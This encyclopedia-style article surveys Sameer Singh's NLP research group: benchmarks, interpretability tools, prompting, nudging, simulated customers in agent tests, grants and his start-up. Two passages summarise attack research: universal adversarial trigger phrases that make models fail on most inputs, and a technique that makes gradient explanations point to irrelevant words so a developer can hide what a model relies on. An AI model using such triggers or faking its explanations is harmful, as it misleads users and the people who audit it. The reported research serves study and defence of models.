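Scoring software can also distort results. When the company Hugging Face added DROP to its public ranking of language models in 2023, most models scored below 10 out of 100, as it reported in *Open LLM Leaderboard*. One cause was that the software cut answers off at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

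### AllenNLP Interpret

The second project returned to explaining models' predictions. Researchers had already published many ways to do this, but the code for each usually worked with only one model or task. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) put five methods into one toolkit that worked with most models in AllenNLP, AI2's free software library for building NLP models.

Three of the methods show which words mattered most to a prediction. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the toolkit calculates the gradient, which is how much the prediction would change if those numbers changed slightly. The simplest method uses the gradient directly. SmoothGrad averages it over several copies of the input with small random changes, which makes the result less erratic. Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank input to the real one.

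The other two methods test the model by altering the text. One replaces words to change the prediction. The other deletes as many words as possible without changing the prediction, often leaving a fragment that people can't interpret.

Unlike LIME, the gradient methods need access to a model's inner workings, but they are much faster, since the simplest one needs only a single calculation. The toolkit included browser-based displays of the results and live demonstrations on tasks such as reading comprehension.

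Two Irvine undergraduates, Jens Tuyls and Junlin Wang, worked on the toolkit with Singh, Gardner, Sanjay Subramanian of AI2 and Eric Wallace. It won the best demonstration paper award at EMNLP 2019, a major NLP conference. Murray reported in *ICS Partnership with AI2 Leads to a New Toolkit* that the selection committee expected it to "stimulate more research".

Wang, Tuyls, Wallace and Singh did some of that research themselves. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), they showed that a developer could combine a model with a second network that barely affects the predictions but dominates the gradients, so that the explanations point to irrelevant words. The toolkit made gradient explanations easy to produce, but there is little reason to trust one from a developer with something to hide.

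### Universal adversarial triggers

Most adversarial examples affect one input at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues, including Gardner and Singh, asked whether one short, fixed phrase could make a model fail on most inputs in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019).

On a standard entailment test, such phrases reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. The researchers found comparable weaknesses in question-answering models and in GPT-2, a text generator. Phrases found with one model often worked on others.

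This makes the problem more serious for anyone deploying a model, because an attacker can reuse a phrase without any technical skill. Some phrases contained words strongly associated with one answer in the training data, which suggests that the entailment models had learned to rely on those words instead of comparing the two sentences. The figures are for models from 2019 and earlier.

### The move to large language models

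Around 2020, the group began working on prompts, the text that people give a language model to make it perform a task. BERT learned by predicting missing words in text, so a researcher can test its knowledge by asking it to complete "Dante was born in ___." A different wording can produce a different answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that uses examples with known answers to choose a prompt's wording. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's top guess was right 43.3% of the time with these prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from earlier work. The model was unchanged, so it could do better than the earlier prompts had shown. But the program adjusted the wording separately for each type of fact, and some of the gain may come from prompts that favour common answers, such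 as large cities for places of birth. Many of the prompts were also unreadable.

GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, could learn a task from a few examples placed in the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that its accuracy could range from near chance to near the best known results, depending on the choice and order of examples. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and to produce words that are common in general. The first author was Tony Zhao of Berkeley, not the group's Zhengli Zhao.

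Their correction needs no extra training data. The program first replaces the real input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then find every answer equally likely. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that GPT-3 gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. For a real review, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. The program divides each probability by the one for the meaningless input:

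positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86

negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

The corrected answer is "negative", because the review made GPT-3 less likely to answer "positive" than it was with no review. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced, but did not remove, the effect of the choice of examples on results.

In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021), Logan, Balažević and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of wording prompts. They found that after they updated the model itself on a few examples, prompts with no instructions or examples worked nearly as well as prompts written by hand. The paper won a best poster award at a NeurIPS workshop.

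### Students and collaborators

Dua, whom the university's 2019 article calls Singh's PhD student, was the first author of DROP. Several of her contemporaries in the group also went into industrial research:

| Doctoral student | Work with Singh | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Dheeru Dua | DROP | Google DeepMind |
| Anthony Chen | Scoring of question answering | Google DeepMind |
| Robert L. Logan IV | Prompts and factual knowledge | Dataminr |
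| Pouya Pezeshkpour | Knowledge graphs | Megagon Labs |
| Dylan Slack | Reliability of explanations | Scale AI |

Much of their work examined how researchers measure success. Chen, Gabriel Stanovsky, Singh and Gardner compared automatic scores for answers with human judgements in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019), which won the best paper award at a workshop on machine reading.

Pezeshkpour, Yifan Tian and Singh studied knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. Tests of programs that fill in missing links usually treat every fact absent from the graph as false, although real graphs omit many true facts. In *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models* (2020), they collected accurate labels for part of an existing graph and concluded that the usual measures often failed to separate complex methods from simpler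 ones. Pezeshkpour held research fellowships from Amazon Web Services and NEC Laboratories, according to UCI NLP.

Tamanna Hossain, Logan, Singh and others applied the group's methods to the pandemic in *COVIDLies* (2020), a collection of 6,761 tweets labelled by experts. A program has to match each tweet to one of 86 false or misleading claims about COVID-19 and then decide whether the tweet agrees with the claim, disagrees or takes no position. The second step is needed because a tweet that repeats a false claim may be correcting it. The paper won best paper at a workshop on NLP and COVID-19.

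Yasaman Razeghi, a co-author of *AutoPrompt*, was also a doctoral student in the group. Preethi Seshadri, Catarina Belem, Shivanshu Gupta and Yu Fei came later.

Wallace co-authored many of these papers but was not one of Singh's doctoral students. He was an undergraduate at the University of Maryland and came to Irvine as an AI2 intern. He then did his doctorate at Berkeley while continuing to work with Singh, and later joined OpenAI. Tuyls, one of the two undergraduates who worked on the toolkit, went on to a doctorate at Princeton.

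## The NSF CAREER award, other honours and work since 2021

In June 2021, UC Irvine announced that Singh had received a CAREER award, a multi-year grant that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to early-career faculty for combined research and teaching. His project, "Detecting, Understanding, and Fixing Vulnerabilities in Natural Language Processing Models", combines problems his group had already been studying separately. Its abstract lists four faults in NLP models: they rely on accidental patterns in their data, cope badly with natural variation in language, fail under adversarial attack and work in only a few domains.

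In the National Science Foundation abstract, a vulnerability is unexpected behaviour when the input changes in a certain way. A model that gives a new answer when someone adds a second question mark has one. The project has three parts:

- *Detecting* means testing behaviours that users specify, as CheckList does, and searching automatically through many others.
- *Understanding* means tracing an error to individual training examples or to patterns in the data.
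- *Fixing* means building the definition of a vulnerability into a model's training, or training the model with annotations based on explanations.

The teaching plan is a data science curriculum for schools, particularly for students from underrepresented communities. The team would develop it with people who build NLP models at universities and companies.

People use NLP to detect hate speech, abuse and misinformation. Singh's stated reason for the work was that mistakes in these tasks can cause "not only a poor user experience" but also bullying and abuse, and can mislead people and change their views.

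### Other grants and honours

Singh had already received two NSF grants in 2018 for related work, as Murray reported in *Professor Singh Awarded Two NSF Grants to Advance Machine Learning* (2018). One, "Explaining Decisions of Black-Box Models via Input Perturbations", continued the approach of LIME. The other, which was closer to his doctoral research, supported methods for building knowledge bases from text, images, numbers and tables together, and for finding relations missing from those knowledge bases.

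A third grant, of $450,000 over three years, funded research on how explanations can go wrong. Singh led the project, working with Dylan Slack and Harvard's Hima Lakkaraju. In UC Irvine's *Professor Sameer Singh Receives NSF Grant to Explore and Address Vulnerabilities* (2020), he named LIME among the techniques that researchers needed to examine before anyone used them in decisions that directly affect people's lives. He wanted to know how such explanations might mislead users and what harm that could do.

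Singh and Lakkaraju then joined Chenhao Tan and Yuxin Chen of the University of Chicago on a project funded by the NSF and Amazon through their joint programme on fairness in AI. Murray writes in *Professor Sameer Singh Awarded Fairness in AI Grant from NSF and Amazon* that the Irvine group's task was to adapt explanations to the user's expertise and to the subgroups the user wanted to examine. The team planned to try this with medical professionals on early seizure detection and tumour diagnosis.

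Singh received a Hellman Fellowship for 2020–21, worth up to $50,000, which supports promising junior faculty. His topic was intuitive explanations of predictions by complex algorithms, according to UCI News' *Five UCI junior faculty named Hellman Fellows for 2020-21*. For 2021–22, Irvine's Academic Senate gave him its Distinguished Early-Career Faculty Award for Research, which recognises outstanding contributions by assistant professors. He credited his students and collaborators in UC Irvine's *Sandy Irani and Sameer Singh Receive Distinguished Faculty Awards*. His university profile also lists him as a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences and as a DARPA Riser, a distinction from the US defence research agency.

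### Arithmetic and training data

The *understanding* part of the CAREER project concerns how errors relate to training data. This is hard to study in large language models because their training data can run to hundreds of gigabytes and many developers keep it private. For *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues therefore chose three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published its 800-gigabyte training collection, the Pile. The CAREER award partly funded the study.

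The researchers asked whether a model that answers arithmetic questions has learned arithmetic. If it has, it should multiply by 23 about as well as by 24, however often each number occurs in its training text. They counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile, and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. They tested the models on 11 tasks, including addition, multiplication and converting units of time. For multiplication, they combined 100 common numbers with every number from 1 to 50 to make 5,000 questions. Each prompt contained 0 to 16 solved examples, and they averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

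Their measure is the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

A model that had mastered the task would have a gap near zero. The largest of the three models, GPT-J-6B, had these results:

| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap, by frequency of first number | Gap, by frequency of first number near the answer |
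|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication, operation hidden | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 points | 42.6 points |
| Addition, operation hidden | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 points | 49.9 points |

In the last two tasks, the researchers replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer it from the examples. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, its training data, but the model's accuracy on 23 and 24 still differed by more than 20 percentage points.

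More examples in the prompt usually raised accuracy, but they often widened the gap too, because accuracy improved mostly on frequent numbers. When the model converted years to months, for instance, accuracy rose from 21.8% with two examples to 56.7% with 16, while the gap stayed near 58 points. Converting decades to years was the exception. With eight examples, the model was right 99.6% of the time and the gap was zero, probably because the task only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number.

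Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency causes the difference. Some round numbers, such as 10 and 20, may be both common in text and easy to multiply by. This could account for part of the gap in multiplication, but it doesn't obviously explain a large difference between 23 and 24. Separating the two explanations would require training models on text in which the frequencies had been changed.

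Under either explanation, a single accuracy score hides that a model is good at some numbers and poor at others, so the researchers recommended that anyone testing reasoning report results for frequent and infrequent terms separately. They thought having no gap between the two might be necessary to claim that a model reasons, but would not prove it. The three models are small and old by current standards, so the sizes of their gaps are not reliable estimates for newer models.

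### Nudging

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but often doesn't do what a user asks, so developers train it further to follow instructions. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) call this second stage alignment in *Nudging*, using the word only in that sense, not for agreement with human values. The stage takes a lot of computing. Part of it took 11,776 hours on H100 chips for one model with 405 billion parameters, and developers normally repeat the stage for every size of model they release.

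Earlier researchers had found that alignment changes a model's choice of token in relatively few places, mostly where the choice affects style, such as how to open an answer. Fei, Razeghi and Singh found that a base model tends to give even its most likely token a low probability in those places. They compared Meta's base model Llama-2-70b with its aligned version on school mathematics problems. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the two versions chose different tokens more than 90% of the time. The probability was below 0.5 for only 11% of all tokens, but these included over 80% of the tokens that alignment changed.

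This suggested that a large model might need help with only a few words, and that a small aligned model could supply them. The method works as follows:

1. The large base model writes until the probability of its favourite next token falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the model family.
2. The small aligned model supplies the next word.
3. The large model continues from there until it is unsure again.
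4. Each time it steps in, the small model also drafts a short continuation. If that draft reaches the end of an answer, the program adds it and stops.

The small model supplies a whole word because different model families divide words into tokens differently. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Llama-2-70b answered 21 when asked how many did not make the cut. With nudging, a smaller model began the answer with "Sure, I'd" and later added "So, let's". The large model then worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

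The researchers tested three model families on 11 standard benchmarks, using aligned models 7 to 14 times smaller than the base models. These are the average scores:

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large aligned model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

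The combination outperformed each of its two models alone in every family, and for Llama-2 and OLMo it slightly outperformed the large aligned model. The most striking result was on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. The large Gemma-2 base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small aligned one 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. The base model could evidently do the task but didn't approach it properly on its own.

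Despite its averages, nudging scored below the large aligned models on some tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it matched the large aligned Llama-2 model but trailed by about 8 points in the other two families. The researchers also reported results at the thresholds that worked best, so the scores are somewhat optimistic for a new model whose best threshold is unknown.

With stored intermediate results, nudging took only about 15% longer than the base model alone. Proxy tuning, a rival method that compares the models' probabilities at every token, took 18.6 times as long as nudging in a test without such storage. It also scored lower in all three model families. Nudging can also combine models from different families. Gemma-2-27b paired with a small Llama-2 model outperformed the large aligned Llama-2 model on several tasks.

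On open-ended and safety-related instructions, GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as good as the aligned ones. But the small model intervenes only when the large one is uncertain, so it can't prevent false or harmful statements that the large model generates with confidence. The paper appeared at ACL 2025.

Singh also worked on *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025), which presents a method for generating text faster by producing several interdependent tokens in one call to a model. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

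### Can a language model play the customer?

Many newer benchmarks test agents, language models that carry out tasks such as changing an order in a shop's database. An agent has to talk to a customer, and using people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether results with simulated customers predict results with people. Seshadri did most of the work during an internship at the AI company Cohere, with partial support from the CAREER award.

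They used τ-Bench, a popular benchmark of customer-service tasks. In one task, a customer who regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle wants to change it to the 1,000 ml bottle they recently ordered. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the database exactly as it should be and includes all the required information in its replies.

The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost 9 points without changing the agent.

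For the comparison with people, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then chose three tasks at each of six agent success rates from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, but only 22 AAVE speakers over 55 took part.

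The measure of error is the average distance between success with people and success with simulated customers:

error = the sum, over the six levels, of *w* · |*h* − *s*|

Here *h* is the agent's success rate with people at one level, *s* is its success rate with simulated customers, and *w* is the share of human attempts made at that level. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants, which is 30.8 points higher. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants, which is 21 points lower. Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 points.

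Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall score. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% with simulated customers, so someone who compared only these overall rates would think the simulation was fairly accurate.

Part of the error at the lowest level is probably chance. An agent that normally succeeds at a task one time in five still has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. So some tasks in the 0% group may have been easier than they looked, and would have produced better results on a second run even with the same simulated customer. This doesn't explain the shortfall at the 60% level, although three tasks per level are few to generalise from.

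The differences between groups of Americans are harder to attribute to the choice of tasks, because everyone drew from the same 18:

| Age | Success: Standard American English | Success: AAVE | Error: Standard American English | Error: AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The overall difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Since they selected participants by race and dialect together, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from dialect. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

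Simulated customers also behaved differently from people, using polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9%, and asking questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the user was the main source of failure in 62.2% of cases. A developer who relied on simulation would spend time on the agent's own mistakes and might never see how it handles a customer who misunderstands or leaves something out. However, the human participants were following written instructions for someone else's errand, and some of their mistakes might not occur when customers handle their own orders.

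Simple changes to the simulated customer did not reliably help. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and location improved its match with Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the match by 8.6 points.

The study covered one agent, one language and one kind of task, but a larger comparison produced similar results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), researchers compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. The researchers still recommended simulation for quick, repeatable comparisons, but advised running separate tests with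 people before making claims about real users.

### Spiffy and Envive

Singh also co-founded Spiffy, a Seattle start-up that incorporated in late 2022 and builds AI shopping assistants for brands and shops, and became its chief technology officer. His co-founders were Aniket Deosthali, the chief executive, who had helped build Walmart's AI shopping assistant, and Iz Beltagy and Matthew Peters, both from AI2. GeekWire's *Walmart tech vet, AI2 research scientists are behind new Seattle startup Spiffy* traces the company's core technology to research at AI2.

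In UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025), Singh explained the idea behind the company. He had been frustrated to see people "use one giant LLM [large language model] to do everything for everyone". A brand wants to control what its assistant says, both for legal reasons and to protect its image, and he argued that a model specialised for one merchant is easier to control than a general one. He also said that his academic work on testing whether language models are robust and safe carried over into the company. These are a founder's claims about his own product, and the article includes no test results to support them.

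Spiffy raised about $6 million in its first year. It later changed its name to Envive and raised another $15 million in September 2025, in a round led by Fuse VC, as Axios (2025) reported. In 2025, Envive listed Singh as co-founder and chief technology officer, a post he held alongside his professorship at Irvine. According to Spiffy, he had earlier founded Bloomsbury Inc., which Meta acquired.
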